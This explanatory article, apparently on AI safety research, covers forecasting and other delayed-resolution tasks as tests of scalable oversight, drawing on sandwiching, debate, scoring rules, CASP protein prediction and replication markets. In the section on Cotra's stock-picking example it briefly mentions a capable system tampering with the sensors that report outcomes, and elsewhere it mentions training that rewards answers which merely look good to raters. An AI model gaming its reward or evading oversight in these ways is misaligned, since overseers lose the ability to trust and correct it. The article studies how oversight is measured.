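# Forecasting and other delayed-resolution tasks as tests of AI oversight

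## Judging an answer before anyone can know it

A delayed-resolution task has a correct answer that nobody knows at the time of judging but that becomes known later. Forecasting an election is one example, since the official count later shows who won. AI safety researchers use such tasks to test how well people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. A person gets advice from a capable model and states how likely an event is. The correct answer is unavailable to the person, the model and the people running the test until the event either happens or doesn't.

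These tests address the problem of scalable oversight, which is to find methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The term's meaning has shifted a little, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A 2016 definition concerned the best use of limited human attention, while the definition more common now, from 2022, concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Companies train today's models largely on human ratings of their answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that this works only as far as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the rater can't, training rewards whatever looks good to the rater.

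Most proposed remedies give the overseer (the person or weaker model that must judge an answer) help. In debate, the best-known proposal, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks the winner. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using one of these methods in production, so the evidence for them comes from experiments, and its strength depends largely on how those experiments work.

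### Sandwiching and its ceiling

Checking whether an overseer reached the right answer requires knowing the right answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested getting it from experts. Experimenters choose a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another, then look for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, with software engineers' judgments as the reference. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

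Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into a protocol and tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full protocol, non-experts may use the model however they like but get no help from the experts, not even from existing written material. The experts only grade the results at the end of each round. In the trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people alone got 57.2% right, the model at its best got 65.6%, and people with the model got 75.4%; a published estimate puts experts at 90%. On QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. People alone got 48.6% right, the model at its best got 66.9%, and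 people with the model got 76.8%, compared with 93.5% for people with unlimited time.

These results are encouraging, but the study was small (four people per test, 100 questions per condition), and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge its compromises. They used existing answer keys in place of live experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which kept people trying new tactics but has no counterpart in real oversight. And they dropped one participant from each test because those two beat the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%, which suggests that the gap between non-experts and experts, where the model has to fall, can be quite narrow.

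Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts can get out of a model. But sandwiching only works on questions whose answers someone already has. Designers who know the answers, or can look them up, may pick questions on which their method does well or keep adjusting the instructions until the overseers answer correctly, even without intending to cheat. The answers may also be in the model's training data, since Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web.

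The larger difficulty is that the model must be weaker than some available human, but the case that motivates the field is one with no such human. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on weaker-than-human models, and that the methods may not carry over to stronger ones. Some evidence supports that worry. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

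Cotra anticipated this limit in an appendix to the 2021 essay, which considers a model that picks stocks better than any human analyst, so that no expert could grade it. One of Cotra's suggestions is to train one model on feedback from analysts with every available aid, train another on which stocks actually rose over a year, and compare the two. If the first model does about as well as the second, the aids are working. Researchers can check a method this way without needing an expert to grade the model. Cotra was wary of going further and training powerful systems on outcomes alone, partly because a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that report the outcomes.

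### The design, step by step

Studies vary the details and often skip steps, but a full delayed-resolution test of an oversight method runs like this.

1. The designers write a question together with a resolution rule, which fixes the date and the source that will settle it. "Will the central bank lower its main interest rate at its June meeting, according to the bank's own announcement?" leaves little to dispute afterwards.
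2. The overseer, working alone, states a probability: say, 0.60.
3. The overseer receives the help under test, for instance a debate between two models over whether the cut will come.
4. The overseer states a revised probability: say, 0.75.
5. The designers lock both numbers, so that nobody can change them later.
6. Everyone waits. The time between forecast and resolution, the question horizon, may be days or years.
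7. Somebody applies the resolution rule and records a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not.
8. The designers score both probabilities, average over many overseers and questions, and compare conditions: this kind of help, a rival kind, and none.

Step 1 used to be laborious. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions from web research and resolved them several months later. FutureSearch, the company behind it, estimates that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. On 100 questions that an expert also resolved by hand, the automatic resolver made four errors. That error rate is low, but it still matters because a wrong resolution gives an overseer's best forecasts the worst scores.

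The unaided probability in step 2 is easy to leave out, but a recent debate experiment shows why it is needed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology and rated their confidence, both before and after receiving help. (The answers were already known, so this was not a delayed-resolution study, but it had the same before-and-after structure.) Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.25% to 48.75% among people who heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer. The final figures differ by about nine points, but the changes differ by almost nineteen because the two groups started at different levels.

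Even so, not all of a before-and-after gain comes from the help. With two options, people who start at 41% accuracy and then guess again will move up towards 50%. In a forecasting study, an overseer may also improve just by thinking about the question for another ten minutes. So step 8 needs a control group that gives two probabilities, the same time apart, without help. Asking for the unaided judgment first may also change the effect of the help. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI showed its answer before the person had tried the problem. A test that always asks in this order therefore measures the help under fairly favourable conditions.

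### Scoring a probability

An overseer who says 0.75 is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Grading such statements is an old problem in weather forecasting, and the usual solution comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were "hedging", that is, announcing whatever would suit the grading system instead of what they thought would happen. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0:

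Brier score = (*q* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. (Brier's 1950 formula added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. Sudhir and colleagues use a version of the Brier score in their experiments to avoid infinite penalties. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

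Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating a true belief. Suppose an overseer believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*. The score the overseer should then expect is

Brier: *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

The expected logarithmic loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), so its minimum is also at *q* = *p*.

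Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, |*q* − *y*|, as a counterexample. Under that rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not gets the best expected score by reporting 1. An overseer who was only 60% sure would have a reason to claim certainty, and a study of oversight that used this rule would be measuring how overseers game the score.

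Calibration, a related but separate quality, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier checked it for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time, so they were badly overconfident at the top of the scale. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without telling wet occasions from dry ones. Brier listed ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they distinguished wet occasions from dry ones. Proper scores reward both calibration and this ability to distinguish.

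The overseer from the list above moved from 0.60 to 0.75 after hearing the debate, and the central bank then cut its rate. The Brier score fell from (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, which looks like a clear success for debate.

The lower score is hardly any evidence that the debate helped. Suppose the best possible estimate was 0.60, so that the debate moved the overseer away from a correct belief. The score would still fall 60% of the time, making the debate look helpful. In the other 40% of cases, the score would rise from 0.36 to 0.5625 and show the harm. On average, the debate would worsen the score by 0.0225 per question, which is hard to detect when the score on each question moves by several times that amount. If the best estimate was instead 0.75, the debate would improve the score by 0.0225 per question on average, but would still look harmful a quarter of the time.

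The difference comes from the term *p*(1 − *p*) in the Brier line, where *p* now stands for the best estimate available. This term measures irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no available information or skill could predict, and it is largest for events with a probability near 50%. A set of close calls therefore produces worse scores than a set of near-certainties, whoever does the forecasting. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of forecasts. Researchers running an oversight study have to use the same questions in every condition. They should also choose the scoring rule in advance because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is.

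Better scores don't always mean better oversight. Sudhir and colleagues imagine an overseer who believes whatever the model says. If the model is knowledgeable and honest, this overseer will score very well, better than a careful one who sometimes disagrees, while providing no oversight. They prefer to measure how much more persuasive the model is when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If an overseer assigns the model's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the measure is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. An overseer who believes everything gets zero because the model is equally persuasive in both cases.

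A delayed-resolution study can use this measure by having the model argue "yes" to half the overseers and "no" to the other half, then checking, once the question resolves, which half heard the correct side. The measure is an imperfect fit because when an unlikely event happens, the side that turned out false may well have had the better argument, and an overseer who found it persuasive did nothing wrong.

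### Three ways for an answer to be unknown

An answer can be unknown for several reasons, and a single election can go through all of them. Before the vote, the result does not exist. In the hours after the polls close, it exists, but nobody has counted it. A year later the result is public, but it may be missing from a model's training data if those data stop before election day.

Questions about events not yet determined give the strongest protection, because no expert knows the answer, no designer can steer towards it and no training data contain it. This holds however capable the model is and however careless the experimenter. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a standing test of AI forecasters. Its questions resolve between a week and ten years after the forecast, according to the forecasting firm Good Judgment in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t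 Measure (Yet)*. The disadvantages are the wait and the irreducible uncertainty in every score.

Other answers are already determined but not yet measured, such as the shape of a protein that a laboratory has yet to work out. Here too, the designers cannot anticipate the result, and no model can have memorised it, provided the laboratory keeps its measurements private until the forecasts are in. Chance matters much less than in an election, because a good enough judge could in principle be nearly certain of the answer. A confident wrong answer therefore suggests bad judgment more than bad luck, unless the measurement itself is wrong.

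The weakest protection comes from answers that other people know and the experimenters hide from the judge. Backtesting does this by asking a model to forecast events that have already happened but that it should not know about. Bowkis and colleagues propose, among other things, using finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Sandwiching also relies on hidden answers, which the experts know. Hiding the answer prevents an overseer or model from simply recalling it, but only while the answer stays hidden. Any route by which later information reaches the forecaster counts as leakage. Hiding the answer also does not prevent designers from knowing the outcomes when they choose the questions. Its advantage is speed, because researchers can score a thousand past events in an afternoon.

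## Blind prediction of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but measuring the shape is slow and sometimes fails. Scientists have therefore spent half a century trying to compute the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well they do it by having teams predict, every two years, structures that laboratories have worked out but not published, or expect to work out soon.

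Methods for predicting protein structures seemed to be advancing quickly in the early 1990s, but they did poorly in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", made by people who already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up the CASP contest to rule this out. In the first round, predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random.

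### From secret structure to score

CASP depends on laboratories willing to keep a result to themselves for a few months. For the 2026 round, CASP's call for targets (the structures to be predicted) barred laboratories from publishing their results in papers, preprints, database releases or conference material until the predictions were in. In return, the laboratories may co-author papers in a special journal issue about the round. The first sixteen rounds collected about 1,300 targets. When CASP releases a sequence, a few people already know the structure if it has been solved, but nobody does if the work is still in progress.

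According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, expert teams usually have two weeks per target and fully automatic servers have 72 hours. A team may enter up to five structures for each target and must estimate how accurate each part of each structure is.

Independent scientists then compare the entries with the measured structures. They may not compete in the part of the contest they assess, and they see group numbers instead of names. Slides by Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, show that in 2024 the assessors learned the groups' names only at a meeting after the blind assessment, shortly before the results became public. CASP (2026) lets assessors add new measures of accuracy they consider appropriate, although it also applies the previous round's measures where possible. Blind grading limits the harm this freedom could do, since assessors can't pick a measure to favour a team whose entries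 they can't identify.

The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. It works out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom) and averages the four percentages:

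GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If 70% of the atoms in a prediction are within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and 98% within 8, the GDT is the average of those percentages, 87. Partly correct predictions therefore earn partial credit, and one badly placed loop doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise good one. According to a rough guide by Lupas and colleagues, a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

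### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions in the 2020 round. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached a median GDT of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best entries were below 60. Other groups beat it on only four targets. The assessors ranked groups overall by adding up how far each stood above the average entry. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8. The organisers concluded that the results amounted to a solution of the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins.

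The assessors did not at first believe the results of an entrant they knew only as group 427. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, had a way to check. For almost a decade they had held X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's membrane without being able to work out its structure. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to compute a structure, but a sufficiently accurate prediction can supply it. With group 427's prediction, they solved the structure readily. The best entries from other groups had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use.

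CASP's organisers later sent AlphaFold 2's predictions for seven unsolved targets to the laboratories working on them, and the predictions helped to solve four. This was a stronger check than the contest itself, which normally relies on laboratories to keep their results secret. Nobody had solved these seven structures yet, so no answers could have leaked.

### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

By 2024, the contest's best predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement on 2022, although AlphaFold 3 had come out in the meantime. They attribute this to uncertainty in the measurements, because predictions for most proteins probably already match the measured structures as closely as that uncertainty allows. *CASP16 protein monomer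 structure prediction assessment* reports that at least the overall fold was right for every target. The remaining weak scores came mostly from very large proteins.

Other categories were much further from saturation. For complexes of several proteins, the best entries got about 80% of the contacts between them right on average, but results were poor for three of the eight targets that involved an antibody or similar molecule binding to something. For RNA, which also folds, almost all entries were inaccurate unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Teams also predicted how drug-like molecules sit in a protein. AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran for comparison, did better than every team. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, about the accuracy the organisers think a chemist would want. Predictions of how tightly the molecules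 bind were poor, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between prediction and measurement, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

The 2026 round has only just finished. Partway through the season, CASP counted 269 registered groups. Predictions had closed by 11 September, and the results were due just before a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The information came from the supercomputing centre and consists of rankings, so it doesn't show whether even the best predictions for antibodies have become accurate.

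Comparing 2026 scores with earlier ones will be difficult in any case, because the organisers looked for targets that current systems predict poorly. Their rule of thumb was that a target probably isn't hard enough if AlphaFold 3 predicts its structure well. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the 2020 result, says that CASP targets were already harder to predict than most new structures. Choosing hard targets keeps the contest informative, but the scores then understate how often a biologist can rely on a prediction. An oversight study that picked only questions on which the AI adviser tends to fail would likewise make trusting the adviser look worse than it usually is.

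### When prediction and measurement disagree

Since 2020, a large gap between a predicted protein structure and a measured one may mean that the measurement is wrong. Before then, the error was usually in the prediction. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* notes that only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70 in 2020. Two of the five were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers a protein's shape from magnetic signals between nearby atoms. One possible explanation is that NMR structures tend to be poor. Another is that AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins in crystals and does worse on proteins in solution.

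In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how well both the measured and the predicted structures fit the NMR signals. A laboratory's NMR structure is itself an interpretation of a long list of these signals, so a predicted structure can be scored against the same list. On their scale, a randomly coiled chain would score 0, the best possible fit scores 1, and accurate structures generally score above 0.60.

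For the target labelled T1029, AlphaFold 2 had a GDT of only 47. But the laboratory's own structure fit the signals poorly, scoring between 0.19 and 0.27, and more than half of the contest entries fit them better. The laboratory had used only signals with a clear interpretation and left out many others. Huang and colleagues, together with members of the original team, reanalysed the data using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide. The revised structure scored between 0.66 and 0.69, and AlphaFold 2's GDT against it was about 90.

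Using a prediction to revise the answer it is graded against is circular, and some of the rise from 47 to 90 may come from that. But the case against the original structure doesn't depend on the revision, because the predictions already fitted the laboratory's first list of signals better than that structure did. The revised structure also fits the improved data slightly better than AlphaFold 2's prediction does, so the team did not simply copy the prediction.

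The other low score was a GDT of 67 for target T1027. In this case, unlike the previous one, the laboratory's structure fit the signals better than AlphaFold 2's best attempt, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68 compared with 0.58. GDT alone could not have distinguished the two cases. The T1027 protein moves a good deal, and Huang and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 may have predicted a shape that the protein takes only some of the time.

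Similar problems occur with other methods. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers combine images of many frozen molecules into a three-dimensional map and build a structure to fit it. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, adjusted the best predictions to such maps and found that some regions then fitted better than the laboratories' structures did. In 2024, accurate predictions exposed clear errors in three experimental structures, which the laboratories then corrected. Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2025), in *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, say that the errors would have gone unnoticed if the laboratories had not shared their maps.

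Mulvaney and colleagues also describe a target, H1272, whose map was too blurred in places to build a structure from. The laboratory filled in these parts by fitting predictions from AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, so the reference structure there was itself partly a prediction. Most of the successful methods that year used some version of AlphaFold, which gave many entries an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

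A measurement can reliably judge a prediction only while its errors are small compared with the prediction's. Once the two are similar in size, better predictors stop getting better scores, and the remaining disagreements are hard to interpret. In 2020 the target proteins with the fewest known relatives also tended to have the poorest measurements, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaFold 2's slightly lower scores on them came from worse predictions or from errors in the measurements.

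The same thing could happen in a test of oversight. An overseer who accepted AlphaFold 2's structure for T1029 in 2020 would have been scored as badly wrong then and as right a year later. Keeping the raw data helps because researchers can recheck the measurements. But if they recheck only where the strongest predictor disagrees with a measurement, they will find the measurement errors that count against that predictor and miss those that agree with it. They would do better to recheck a random sample as well, and to decide beforehand what evidence would overturn an answer.

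### Judging entries before the answer arrives

Apart from these cases, CASP is a good model for a delayed-resolution test. The answers are secret but mostly determinate, chance plays a small part, and the wait is only months. However, it has no overseer, because the assessors already have the measured structure when they judge the entries, and nobody tests whether a person with some kind of help could have picked out the good ones earlier.

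One category comes close. In 2024, a group called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 predicted structures for each of many targets, and other teams picked the five they thought most accurate without seeing the answer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured how much accuracy a team lost by trusting its top choice instead of the best structure available. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better independent methods typically lost about 0.05 for single proteins. Choosing by the confidence estimates of AlphaFold 2, the system that produced the structures, lost about 0.02. The 2026 round dropped independent judgments of single-protein predictions.

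That result is less reassuring for oversight than for biology, because AlphaFold 2 has no stake in which structure a judge picks, and researchers can check its confidence against decades of measured structures. An overseer who relied on a system's self-assessment would be like the credulous overseer that Sudhir and colleagues imagine, who scores well while the system is honest but provides no oversight. Some systems also judge their own work poorly. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general-purpose coding agents can predict structures reasonably well with access to databases, but choose among their own attempts barely better than chance.

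CASP has also tried giving teams help partway through. In 2024, teams received the MassiveFold structures as an additional step after a target's release. Overall accuracy did not improve, though some of the weaker groups did better. In the drug-binding category, teams predicted binding strength a second time after receiving the measured structures, and their predictions did not improve either. Both exercises resemble the before-and-after design of an oversight test, except that the teams receiving help were producing answers rather than judging someone else's as overseers would.

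Predictions can also be judged before any laboratory has solved the structure, but it may then take a long time to check the judgments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 47 research groups modelled ten proteins of the virus and supplied 700 sets of accuracy estimates, according to *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment*. Laboratories had solved only two of the ten structures by the time the results came out. CASP avoids a long wait by choosing proteins whose structures a laboratory is about to solve.

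In the Anthropic and Adaptyv *Protein Design Competition*, held in autumn 2026, entrants design new proteins for a given purpose, and an automated laboratory makes and tests them. Because the proteins are new, there is no existing structure for an outside laboratory to keep secret. The sponsors set aside more than $1 million to test over 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 each. An overseer could predict which designs will work before the laboratory makes them, and the budget would be the main limit on the number of such predictions.

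## Betting on whether studies will replicate

In a replication market, researchers bet on whether published findings in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields will appear again when another team repeats the study with new data. About half the time, they don't. This task is closer to an overseer's job than CASP is, because the researchers judge other people's answers instead of producing their own.

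### How the market works

According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Robin Hanson first suggested betting on scientific questions in a paper on whether gambling could save science. A hypothesis is hard to bet on because no single event settles it. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* offers a solution in which traders bet on the outcome of one experiment, judged by a rule everyone knows in advance.

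Replication markets follow that procedure. The replicating team writes down its method and planned analysis before collecting data and asks the original authors for comments. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original that is statistically significant at the 5% level. This means that an effect at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

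*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that four such projects shared. Researchers who had signed up through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter first gave a probability for each finding in a survey. They then received tokens and spent up to two weeks trading contracts, each worth one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it failed. They could read the original paper and the replication plan. Afterwards the organisers exchanged tokens for money. Someone who thinks a finding has an 85% chance of replicating will buy at a price of 0.70. Buying pushes the price up, so the final price works as a collective forecast.

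Thin markets often lack a partner for a trade, so a computer program stands ready to buy and sell at prices set by a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* ends up with

*b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the finding replicates, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it fails,

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. This is the trader's logarithmic score minus the previous trader's, so the market keeps the main virtue of a proper scoring rule. Say *b* is 1, the price is 0.50 and a trader believes 0.80. Moving the price to 0.80 wins 0.47 or loses 0.92, for an expected gain of 0.19. Pushing on to 0.95 wins 0.64 or loses 2.30, and the expected gain shrinks to 0.05.

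### Four rounds and a simple rival

Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran the earliest of the four rounds, on studies from three psychology journals. Camerer and colleagues (2016) followed with experiments from two leading economics journals. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues covered 21 studies in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). The remaining round covered Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. The table gives the results as pooled by Gordon and colleagues, who counted a price or average survey answer of 0.50 or more as a prediction that the study would replicate.

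| Round | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

The pooled 73% is clearly better than chance, but in two of the rounds the markets did not do much better, if at all, than making the same prediction for every study. In economics, predicting that every study would replicate scores 61%, the same as the market. In psychology, predicting that every study would fail scores 62.5%, against the market's 70%. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), a critique from a psychology blog, found that the psychology markets' advantage over this rule was not statistically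 significant, and that the second of their two batches did much worse than the first.

Prices were also too high, averaging 0.63 although only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, 28 did, while only 47 of the 72 predicted successes replicated. An overseer could therefore treat a low price as a good reason to doubt a finding, but a high price would be only weak evidence that it will replicate.

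It isn't clear that trading adds much to simply asking people. The markets' seven-point lead over surveys could be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues did find that the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome was smaller for markets (0.384) than for surveys (0.423), and the difference was statistically significant. But exaggerating certainty can improve a forecaster's score on this measure, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so some of the markets' advantage may come from the measure.

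A harder test for the markets is to compare them with a simple rule based on the original study's *p*-value, which most of the papers report. The *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Among the 103 findings, about 74% of those with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A rule that predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) likewise concludes that such rules are nearly as good as markets and much easier to apply to thousands of articles. Market prices carry finer information than a yes-or-no rule, however, since their correlation with outcomes is 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two *p*-value categories.

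Later markets opened at a price based on the *p*-value, so comparing the opening and final prices shows what trading added. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening price was right 76% of the time and the final price 69%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that trading helped. Tests of AI oversight need a similar comparison, because a debate between two models may look useful even when a simple rule would do as well on the same questions.

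Twardy (2021), who led one of the later projects, thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible. He pointed out that the four early markets were one-offs in which traders got no feedback and so could not learn, and that the *p*-value rule and the markets made different predictions, so combining them could help. Results from the newest round do not support his estimate. *Using Prediction Markets and Forecasting Surveys* (Dreber and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28 studies, of which 57% replicated, although market prices implied 70%. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69).

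### SCORE

A full replication costs about $10,000 and a forecast about $660, according to a Replication Markets team member commenting on Statistical Modeling's *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). The team member hoped to get the cost of a forecast below $100. The US defence research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to find out whether cheap judgments could cover a literature too large to test. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that Adam Russell, who originated the programme, had in mind a kind of credit score for science. The programme drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

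Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets on about 3,000 claims, in monthly rounds of roughly 300. The other team, repliCATS, had small groups judge each claim, discuss it and judge it again. The team then combined the answers mathematically. Its dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and 38 ways of combining the answers.

The final replications came out in April 2026. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, completed tests of 164 papers, about 4% of the total, and 49.3% replicated. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and repliCATS had a median of 68%, with a range of 59% to 78%. Both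 had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning that a finding that replicated had a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than one that failed (guessing would give 50%).

With 37 outcomes, the margin of error on 73% is about ±14 percentage points. Zimmer gives a similar figure, about three-quarters right, for a larger set of 132 replications. The Center for Open Science's summary reports 76% and 78% for the best-performing metric. When dozens of ways to combine answers are checked against only 37 outcomes, some will look accurate by luck, so the medians are safer to rely on.

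SCORE's results also resolved an older set of forecasts. In August 2019, before trading on individual claims began, 226 researchers predicted the programme's overall replication rate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that their average forecast was 49%, almost exactly the rate Tyner and colleagues found more than six years later. The forecast was also close to the rate in earlier projects, so the researchers may have done little more than assume that SCORE's rate would be similar.

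Their more specific predictions did badly. They expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. Economics actually had the lowest, at 42.5%, and education the highest, at 63.1%. They also expected newer papers to replicate more often, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year. The samples for single fields were small (24 papers in economics and 13 in education), so the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the researchers interested in economics, who had been more optimistic about the field than everyone else.

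The programme originally aimed to automate all this. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three AI systems designed to predict what human experts would say about a claim. One was a market in which bots traded with each other. The systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but could not tell findings that replicated from findings that didn't. A review on PREreview describes a similar failure in another experiment on SCORE claims. An all-machine market gave all 30 test claims prices between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate.

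These systems were purpose-built, so their failures are poor evidence about the general-purpose language models of late 2026. If a current model were tested on the same claims, it might already have seen the outcomes in its training data, because they have been public since April. New replications would avoid this problem. SCORE left more than 3,700 of its papers untested, and people have already recorded forecasts for most of them, so researchers could use each new replication to score a model and the human forecasters on equal terms.

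### Paying for answers that mostly never come

SCORE asked people to judge thousands of claims when it could afford to test only about one in twenty. This can work because the forecasters don't know which claims will be tested. Suppose the organisers would like to pay a forecaster an amount *R* for a good forecast on each claim, but can test only a fraction *π* of the claims. They pay *R*/*π* on the tested claims and nothing on the others. The expected payment per claim is

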